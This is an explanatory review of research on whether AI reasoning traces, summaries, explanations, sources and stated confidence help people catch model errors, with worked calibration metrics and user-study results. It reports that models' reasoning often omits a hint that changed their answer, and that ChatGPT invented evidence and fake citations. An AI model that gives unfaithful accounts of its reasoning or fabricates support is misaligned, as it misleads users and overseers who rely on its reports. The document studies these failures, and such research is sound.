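# Can people check AI answers by reading the reasoning, and does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

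## What users are shown, and how trust and confidence are measured

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are correct, so someone asking about an unfamiliar subject often has no quick way to tell which ones to doubt. Two features of these products might help. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users those steps or a version of them. A model can also express a level of certainty in its output, as a number or in words, which is called its stated confidence.

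Researchers have used experiments on readers, interventions on models, benchmarks and records of actual use to study whether seeing a model's reasoning or stated confidence helps people catch its mistakes. Comparing the results takes some care, because "showing the reasoning" can refer to several quite different displays, and two reasonable measures of success can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

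### What appears on the screen

The simplest display is the answer alone, which is often the default for software developers who use a model through an API, the interface one program uses to send requests to another. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, the API returns only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, lists an empty thinking field as the default for recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

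A model has usually generated much more text than its answer. The text it generates before the final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Mechanically, the trace is ordinary output, made up of tokens that restate the problem, try approaches and check intermediate results. The model then generates its answer from text that includes those tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A sample usage record in *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of that guide, lists 1,024 reasoning tokens in an output of 1,186, which leaves about a seventh of the output for the reader.

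Some companies provide the whole trace. The API described in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns it in a field beside the answer. In one sample, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the trace shows the model working out that today is 19 April 2026, so it must ask the weather tool about the 20th. This access makes DeepSeek's models convenient for research. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used traces from DeepSeek R1 because closed models did not provide them.

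OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning trace from users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives two reasons: a trace may contain material that would break the company's rules for answers, and competitors could use it. Even for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing the raw text to end users. Anthropic made Claude's raw thought process visible when it introduced extended thinking, partly because watching it makes answers easier to understand and check. Its current API has no setting that returns the raw text, and Anthropic now cites preventing misuse as a reason.

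Instead of the trace, users of these products can see a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of it. For Claude, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Google describes its summaries as synthesized versions of the raw thoughts. Summaries can read much like the raw thoughts. For example, OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and continues in the first person about keeping the answer brief.

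In the Claude app, the summary appears in an expandable section above the reply, and it sometimes cuts off where a safety system has flagged the content. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends reading the summary to verify how Claude reached its conclusion. This seems to overstate what readers can check, because one model wrote the summary from another model's text, and readers can't see the original.

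A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the model has produced the answer. Any chat product will generate one if the user asks "why?". The model writes it from the conversation so far, which may not include the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's API drops the traces of earlier turns unless the model used a tool in them. OpenAI's models also worked without earlier reasoning by default until GPT-5.6, which carries it forward where available. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for R1's answers. Some participants saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and others saw a two-sided one with arguments for and against.

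The layout of the reasoning also varies. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from its "representation", the form in which a user sees it. The paper compares six formats, including a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into subproblems.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its internal probabilities or from what it writes. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might produce next, and researchers with access to those probabilities can use them to estimate certainty. Commercial products often withhold them, but researchers can ask any model to state its confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows each four-choice question with a request for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, explaining that 100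 means certain and 25 is the level of a guess. Outside such tests, models seldom give a number unless the user asks for one, and instead express certainty in phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Both the numbers and the phrases are generated text, like the rest of the reply. *Confidence Bench* acknowledges that a reported probability may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt framed the request.

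### Correctness, validity and faithfulness

When an AI model gives reasoning with its answer, a reader can ask whether the answer is right, whether the reasoning is valid, and whether the reasoning matches how the model actually produced the answer. This last property is called faithfulness, and it is easy to confuse with validity.

Displayed reasoning can be valid without showing what led the model to its answer, as an example from Anthropic's guide illustrates. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The displayed reasoning follows Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. Each step is valid and the answer is correct. If the prompt had also contained the note "answer key: 21", and the model would have answered 7 without it, the same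 steps would still prove the answer, but they would omit the note that changed it.

If the model writes a remainder of 22 in the second line but still ends with 21, the answer is right even though the reasoning contains an error. If it carries the 22 through correctly, it arrives at 1, which is wrong, but the text may be a faithful record of how the model made the mistake.

The case of the note resembles a real experimental design. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from an AI research institute in Alberta, describes work in which researchers find questions where a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, then search the trace for any mention of the hint. The models did not reliably mention it. A reader can compare an answer with a reference or check a proof line by line, but nobody can establish faithfulness by reading, because that requires running the model again to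 see what it would have answered under other conditions.

Whether readers need to know how the model reached its answer depends on what they are checking. A valid derivation is enough to check a greatest common divisor, even if the model found the number another way. But a bank employee may want to know whether an applicant's surname influenced a recommendation to refuse a loan. A valid argument from income and debts does not settle that, because the surname could still have affected the recommendation.

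Clinicians use the term confabulation when patients with certain memory disorders fill a gap in memory with a false recollection, often a detailed one, that they believe. Psychologists later extended the term to healthy people who explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. A language model confabulates when it presents plausible content as true without a basis for it. The content may be a fact, a source or an account of the model's own reasoning. The term describes the model's output and does not imply that the model has anything like a patient's sincere belief.

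Much of the literature uses the term "hallucination", mostly for invented facts. Palod and colleagues note that such output often matches correct output in tone and fluency. Specific details can make it more convincing. People reasonably take a court case with a name, a year and a page number as a sign that somebody looked it up, but a model can generate an invented citation by the same process as a real one. Every display described above has the same problem. A trace can describe a check that never took place, a summary can add a connection that was not in the trace, and a stated confidence of 87% can be as unfounded as the answer it accompanies.

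### Measures for readers

Most of the experiments ask people to rate whether an explanation helped, but these ratings measure readers' impressions, and readers can like an explanation that doesn't improve their judgement. Measures that compare what people accept with what is true are more informative.

Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and asked them to mark each as correct or incorrect. This design gives two rates, the share of right answers that a participant accepts and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both rates and someone who rejects everything scores zero on both, but neither has told right answers from wrong ones. The difference between the rates measures that ability. A display that raises both rates by the same amount makes people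 more trusting but no more discerning, which is roughly Palod and colleagues' criticism of full traces.

They also report a quantity they call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust differs from the overreliance rate in its denominator, which is the number of answers accepted rather than the number of wrong answers shown. A participant who accepts three of four right answers and two of four wrong ones has an overreliance rate of 50% and a false trust of 40%. A very cautious participant who accepts only one answer, a right one, has a false trust of zero despite rejecting three other right answers. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. If 95 answers in 100 are right, a person who accepts all of them without reading any of the reasoning has a false trust of only 5%. Palod and colleagues made half their answers wrong for this reason, so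 their percentages do not apply directly to products that err less often.

To test how well readers judge the reasoning itself, experimenters usually plant an error in a sound reasoning trace and ask readers whether they see one. A reader who calls every trace faulty would catch every error, so experimenters also include traces without errors and count false alarms, which are reports of an error where there is none.

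In a stricter test, readers must locate the faulty step. In Lim and colleagues' protocol, each altered trace contains exactly one intended error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants point to the step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which are decoys. The traces averaged just under four steps, so random pointing would find the right one about a quarter of the time, and a score for locating errors is hard to interpret without that baseline.

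### Measures for confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model can do perfectly on one and badly on the other, and the common measures differ in how much they reflect each.

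Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

The Brier score skips the grouping. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the mean squared difference, and lower is better:

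Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

One advantage of the Brier score is that overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the stated confidence is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. The baseline used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues is 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random on a four-choice question and stating 25% confidence.

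AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It compares every right answer with every wrong one. Each pair scores 1 if the right answer got the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two tied and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average score. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Because only the order matters, a model that divided all its confidence levels by ten, giving 9% instead of 90%, would have the same AUROC.

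An example with ten answers, six of them correct, shows how much the measures can disagree. Models A and B each give 90% confidence to five answers and 60% to the other five. A third model gives 60% to all ten.

| | Model A | Model B | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among the 90% answers | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none given |
| Right among the 60% answers | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
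| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.165 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

Model A's confidence is off by 0.3 in its upper group and matches its accuracy in the lower one. Each group holds half the answers, so its ECE is 0.15. Model B's confidence is 0.1 too low in the upper group and 0.4 too high in the lower, so its ECE is 0.25. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. Over the ten answers, the total is 2.85 for A and 1.65 for B. Each model has 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 12, which is no better than chance. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and the same in 4.

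B has the worse ECE, but almost any user should prefer it. Someone with time to check five of the ten answers would check the five with 60% confidence. That would catch all four of B's mistakes but only two of A's, missing the two with 90% confidence. The model that gives every answer 60% confidence has a perfect ECE but doesn't help the user choose which answers to check.

B's fault is also easier to correct. A user who had noticed the pattern over many answers could read B's 90% as 100% and its 60% as 20%, which would lower the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.08 on these ten answers. Relabelling A's numbers helps much less, because both its groups are 60% right. The best correction is to read every figure as 60%, which makes A equivalent to the third model.

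ECE is still useful to a person deciding whether to act on a single answer, with no others to rank it against, because that person needs the stated confidence to match the chance that the answer is right. But ECE depends on how one groups the answers by confidence, a weakness ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge in their own choice of ten equal bands. If a single band had run from 50% to 100%, A and B would both have scored 0.15, because B's underconfidence at the top of the range would have cancelled part of its overconfidence at the bottom.

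ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but in the table B has the lower Brier score and the higher ECE. A lower Brier score can also come from better discrimination or higher accuracy, so a ranking by Brier score is partly a ranking by accuracy. For example, a model that always states its true average accuracy scores 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, with no difference in calibration or discrimination.

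All of these measures are harder to apply when a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know, because there is no probability to score. Dropping those questions would make a model that declines the hard ones look better than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues enter a random choice at 25% confidence. This treats every refusal as an admitted guess, even when the model declined for another reason, such as copyright.

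## Experiments in which people judge answers with and without the reasoning

Researchers can test whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes by showing one group an AI answer alone and another group the same answer with its reasoning, then comparing what each group accepts. The results so far are discouraging, though more mixed than some of the papers suggest. In experiments that counted right and wrong answers separately, people who saw an explanation still accepted roughly half of the wrong answers or more. Some displays helped a little, and the differences between them suggest when reading is worth the effort.

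### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to the situation of someone asking about an unfamiliar subject. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and assigned 25 to each of five groups. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough from school to follow an explanation, but most were unlikely to be able to ignore what they were shown and solve the problems themselves. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

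One group saw only the problem and the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation, or arguments for and against the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The paper reports the share of right answers that each group accepted, and the share of accepted answers that were right, known as precision. Since each person saw as many wrong answers as right ones, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

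wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The trace group accepted 76.0% of right answers with a precision of 57.9%, which works out to accepting about 55% of wrong answers. The table gives the results for all five groups, including the difference between the two acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgements |
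|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.1% | 12.5 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 16.7 | 58.3% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative". This is partly true of the one-sided explanation. Acceptance of both right and wrong answers was higher with it, though the increase was larger for right ones. The conclusion doesn't fit the results for the trace, because the trace group accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper, which seems to include a few more participants, shows almost no difference for wrong answers, with 54.2% accepted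 with the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace.

Palod and colleagues also write in the abstract that arguments for and against were the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace group made just as many correct judgements. They made different mistakes because they accepted more of both the right and wrong answers. Similarly, the introduction states that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the paper's results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but that limitation applied to every group.

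The groups are too small to show whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge answers. The paper's regressions compare each of the other groups with the one that saw arguments for and against, so they don't test the trace against the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent gives the trace group an advantage of 6.6 percentage points over the answer-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +17. The advantage of arguments for and against over the answer alone is statistically significant in the regression (p = 0.03), but this was one of 15 comparisons, and the paper's simpler comparison of the two percentages gives an interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The safest finding is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whichever display they saw.

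A larger experiment found a similar pattern for explanations of factual answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers wrote most of Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT, and chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

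People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the questions were misleading, so the absolute levels of agreement mean little outside this experiment, but the direction of the changes is more informative. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, and somewhat more for right ones, as it did with the one-sided explanations in the exam experiment.

In the earliest of these experiments, seeing an AI's verdict and explanation made people more accurate on average but less accurate when the AI was wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. People who saw only the claim judged 59% correctly, and people who also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation judged 74% correctly. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Seeing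 the verdict and explanation raised accuracy from 61% to 87% on those claims, but lowered it from 49% to 35% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

Someone who accepted every verdict the model gave would have scored 78%, slightly more than the people who read the explanations and decided for themselves. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because nobody saw the verdict alone. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and each condition had only 16 people.

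### Scores, trust and self-assessment

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could replace an AI's wrong answers with right ones, which is harder than judging whether an answer is right. In the study, 559 people worked on ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They had to consult an AI assistant in a chat window at least once per problem before choosing an answer. The problems were selected so that the assistant was right on five of the ten. Someone who always copied it would score 5, and scoring higher required correctly overruling it at least once.

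One group received only the assistant's answers, another received a reasoning summary with each answer, and a third received a full reasoning trace before each answer. Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
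| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score of participants' confidence | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Minutes taken | 43 | 59 | 51 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. Trust was significantly higher with the summary, but scores were almost the same. Based on the published averages and their spread, the summary is unlikely to have raised scores by more than about 0.25 problems out of ten. The summary group took 16 minutes longer on average, but part of that time went on rating questions that the answer-only group did not have.

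The full-trace group scored significantly lower than either of the other groups, but the trace may not have been the cause. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's traces, so this group used the smaller gpt-oss-20b instead. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but their explanations may have differed in clarity or in how convincing their mistakes were.

The layout also differed. People in the full-trace group saw the assistant's answer only if they pressed a button after the trace appeared. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer. But skipping the button also meant missing the correct answer on the five problems the assistant got right. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to show one model's traces and summaries of those traces in the same layout, which is roughly what the researchers propose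 as a next step.

All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, and people's estimates had almost no correlation with their actual scores. For confidence in individual answers, every group's average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a participant would get by always stating 50%. Participants' confidence only slightly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.59), and neither kind of reasoning improved this.

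People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI overestimated their performance slightly more than others did. So did people who found the assistant more interesting and enjoyable to use. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a smooth, engaging exchange for a sign that they did well. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well might have led them to rate the assistant more highly.

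Participants' own descriptions suggest that many never really checked the reasoning. In the group shown full traces, 35% described using the assistant mainly as a source of answers, while 21% said they formed their own answer first, then compared it with the assistant's reasoning. In the group shown summaries, the figures were 28% and 29%. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that products ask users for their own thinking before showing the model's, but their experiment did not test this.

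In the exam experiment, how much people liked an explanation was also a poor guide to its value. After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, and the traces were the only display that came directly from the model's process.

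When participants in the trace group called the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones (counts calculated from the published percentages), so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. A trace that leaves the reader confused or dissatisfied may therefore be a useful warning. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

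Explanations can also make people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question if they were not satisfied with Theta's response. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who did so from 65% to 28%, almost the same share as for right answers with an explanation.

A small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), found a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation, which involves estimating how far one party can trust another. With step-by-step explanations from a language model, their accuracy improved by 29% and their confidence rose by 25%. This does not show that they became better at noticing wrong answers, because overall accuracy can rise entirely from accepting more right ones, which accounted for much of the gain in the 2023 experiment on claims.

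### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation mostly makes people accept more answers, one remedy is to have the model argue both sides. In the exam experiment, people who saw both sides accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 58% for people who saw only the case in favour. No other two displays differed as clearly in how many wrong answers people accepted.

Si and colleagues had tried the same idea three years earlier and found a drawback for everyday use. Showing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where that explanation was right. People who read both sides had to choose between them without knowing ChatGPT's own verdict, and they lost some of the benefit of a model that was usually right.

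Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the share of its answers that are right, then

correct judgements = *a* × (accuracy on right answers) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy on wrong answers)

The figures from the 2023 experiment imply that people would judge answers equally well with one-sided and two-sided explanations if the model were right 60% of the time. The exam experiment gives nearly the same threshold, about 61%. People would make more correct judgements with two-sided explanations below the threshold and with one-sided explanations above it. Palod and colleagues set their model's accuracy at 50%, which favoured the two-sided display. The calculation assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a more accurate model, which they might not. It also counts every mistake equally, but someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting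 a wrong answer, such as a pharmacist checking a dose, could reasonably prefer the two-sided display even from a model that is right 95% of the time.

The method also depends on the quality of the weaker argument. People in the 2023 experiment most often explained their choices by saying that one side was more convincing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for opposing conclusions, but in about a quarter of cases both arguments supported the same one, which gave readers a strong hint. In other cases, ChatGPT invented evidence for the side it had been asked to argue. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which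 ranking was correct, because both statements were equally specific.

The exam experiment used a newer model, and a published example from it has a different weakness. The AI answered a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer was a list of errors somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one-half, rather than actual mistakes in the solution. An attentive reader might take such a vague objection as a sign that the answer was right, but a less confident reader might reject the answer because of it.

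### Sources

A link to a source lets readers check an answer against something the model did not write. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding three links to some of Theta's responses. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta's answers, and how accurate the participants were when Theta was right half the time.

| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
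|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources without an explanation raised people's agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered it with its wrong ones, and the two effects differed significantly. People agreed with more of the wrong answers when the response contained both an explanation and sources than when it contained only sources. Kim and colleagues suggest that a satisfying explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources, and recommend placing the links above the explanation.

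Most participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful participants were likelier to do so. All the links were real and relevant, which is not always the case in practice. The researchers warn that poor or fake sources could do harm by making a response look more credible. Several participants wrote that they trusted an answer more just because it had sources.

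Si and colleagues tested a stronger form of the same aid by showing people the source text. One group saw no AI verdict, only the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had found. They judged 73% of the claims correctly, about the same as the group that read ChatGPT's explanations. But on claims where the explanation was wrong, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for the group that read the explanations. They also took longer, at two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

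Another group saw both the explanation and the passages. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, this group was right 43% of the time, less often than the group that saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, the difference is uncertain, but in the much larger experiment on Theta, people also caught fewer errors when they saw a fluent explanation with the evidence than when they saw the evidence alone.

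### When checking is easier than solving

If checking reasoning is as hard as solving the problem, showing it can't do much to help people catch errors, because anyone able to check it could also solve the problem and compare answers. Reasoning is most useful to people who can recognise whether it is sound but could not have found the solution themselves, or would have needed much longer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite on this point, treat the ability to verify an answer as central to whether an explanation helps.

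The calculus problem from the exam experiment shows how large the gap between checking and solving can be. The task is to integrate *x*² cos *x* ÷ (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The fraction makes this look very difficult, but there is a trick. Replacing *x* with −*x* gives a second integral with the same value, in which the denominator is 1 + *e*⁻ˣ. Adding the two integrals removes the fractions, because

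1 ÷ (1 + *e*ˣ) + 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) = 1

Twice the original integral therefore equals the integral of *x*² cos *x*, which is a standard exercise, so the original integral is π²/4 − 2. Few school-leavers would think of the trick, but many could check it, for example by setting *x* to 1, which gives 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. A reader who gets this far has learned something about the answer that they could not learn from its confident tone.

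Some logic problems have no such shortcut. In one problem that Fernandes and colleagues used, people had to decide which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. To check an explanation of why one option is the closest match, the reader has to compare that option with the other four, which is most of what answering the question requires. This may be one reason the summaries did not raise scores.

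With factual questions, readers can check an explanation for contradictions more easily than they can check whether it is true. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, other features of those questions may explain some of the difference. In the 2023 experiment, people who rejected a wrong explanation also most often pointed to a contradiction. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the statement that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation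 gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx.

Readers could catch these errors because the model had given the right facts and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. If the explanation had given Brazil's population as 300 million, it would have been consistent, and a reader without a source would have seen no sign of the error. Invented detail is dangerous partly because it supports the wrong answer and removes the contradiction that might have exposed it. Kim and colleagues add that readers may miss even a contradiction when a response is long or requires specialist knowledge.

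Checking an answer may not be worth the effort even when it is possible. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, reading the reasoning would reveal the error with probability *d*, and accepting a wrong answer causes a loss *L*. Ignoring the risk of rejecting a right answer by mistake, reading is worthwhile only if the reader values the time and effort it takes at less than *p* × *d* × *L*. In the exam experiment, a correct judgement was worth 25 cents. If the trace group's 6.6-point advantage came from reading, participants earned less than two extra cents per trace on average. Many had little reason to read closely, and a person with a medical or legal question might take more care. But people also ask chatbots many questions where the stakes are low and the answer is usually right, and by this calculation they are better off not reading the reasoning for those.

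Before each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve the problem themselves. When people said they could not, they judged 47% of answers correctly without any reasoning and 59% with the trace, the best result of any display. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% correctly without reasoning and 64% with the trace. This roughly fits the idea that the trace mainly helps people who can follow a solution they could not have produced. But people sorted themselves into these categories, some of which contained few judgements, and 47% is worse than guessing, which suggests the data are quite noisy.

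None of these experiments varied the difficulty of checking while keeping the task the same. Fernandes and colleagues propose doing this by comparing problems whose answers are easy to check, using a calculator or a search, with problems whose answers are not. Experiments with planted errors test more directly whether readers can check a step.

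## Experiments in which errors are planted in the reasoning

When someone accepts a wrong answer to a hard exam problem, it is unclear whether they overlooked a mistake or could never have recognised it. Planting errors in the reasoning can help researchers tell which. Because they know which step they altered, they can count how many errors people detect and locate, and how often people flag sound reasoning as wrong.

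*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example about whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. The sound reasoning says that Miami is in Florida, on the Atlantic, lists the states that border the Pacific, and concludes that the answer is no. The altered reasoning says first that Miami is in California, then that it is on the Atlantic, and reaches the same answer. A reader can catch the error by knowing where Miami is, or by noticing that the first two sentences can't both be true.

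People are generally better at finding planted errors than at judging the exam problems in the previous section, where they accepted about half of the wrong answers. Their detection rate ranges from about 40% for missing steps to over 90% for wrong calculations or false premises in very short texts.

### School arithmetic in four displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 American undergraduates to check four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. The planted errors came from an existing dataset and were of nine types: wrong calculations, counts, unit conversions, operators and formulas; values that did not match the problem; contradictory steps; missing steps; and invented information.

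Each student saw ten solutions in one of four displays. One display was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as highlighted steps, simplified computer code, or a graph with arrows between quantities. The interactive displays all kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised its key figures, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
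|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty. Someone who marked every solution as incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Students could not have known this, but a display could still raise scores just by making people more suspicious.

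Zhou and colleagues call these scores error detection rates, although they include the one sound solution. The true detection rate depends on how people judged that solution. With plain text, students judged an average of 7.35 solutions out of ten correctly. They therefore detected between 6.35 of the nine errors (71%), if they all recognised the sound solution, and 7.35 (82%), if they all misjudged it. The same calculation for the graph gives 84% to 95%, so students who used it detected more errors. It is hard to establish whether they also raised more false alarms, because each person judged only one sound solution, which gives about 31 judgements per group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that adding a sound solution for each type of error would have made the session too long.

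The figures for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, because a reader can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. The gap between plain text and the graph is also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points. The differences in time were small, and none between any two displays was statistically significant. The paper reports the same test result for accuracy, location and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is presumably a copying mistake. However, in separate tests, accuracy was higher with each interactive display than with plain text, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.047.

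Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays within each of the nine types of error and found no significant differences, although the interactive displays tended to do better on most types. They take this as a sign that the benefit extends across different kinds of error. That may be true, but each student saw only one error of each type, which is too few to show whether, for example, a graph helps more with a missing step than with a wrong multiplication.

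All the students had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems were meant for children in grades 3 to 8, so the students could have solved the problems themselves and compared answers. Those who read plain text still missed between 20% and 30% of the errors, after spending about a minute on each solution.

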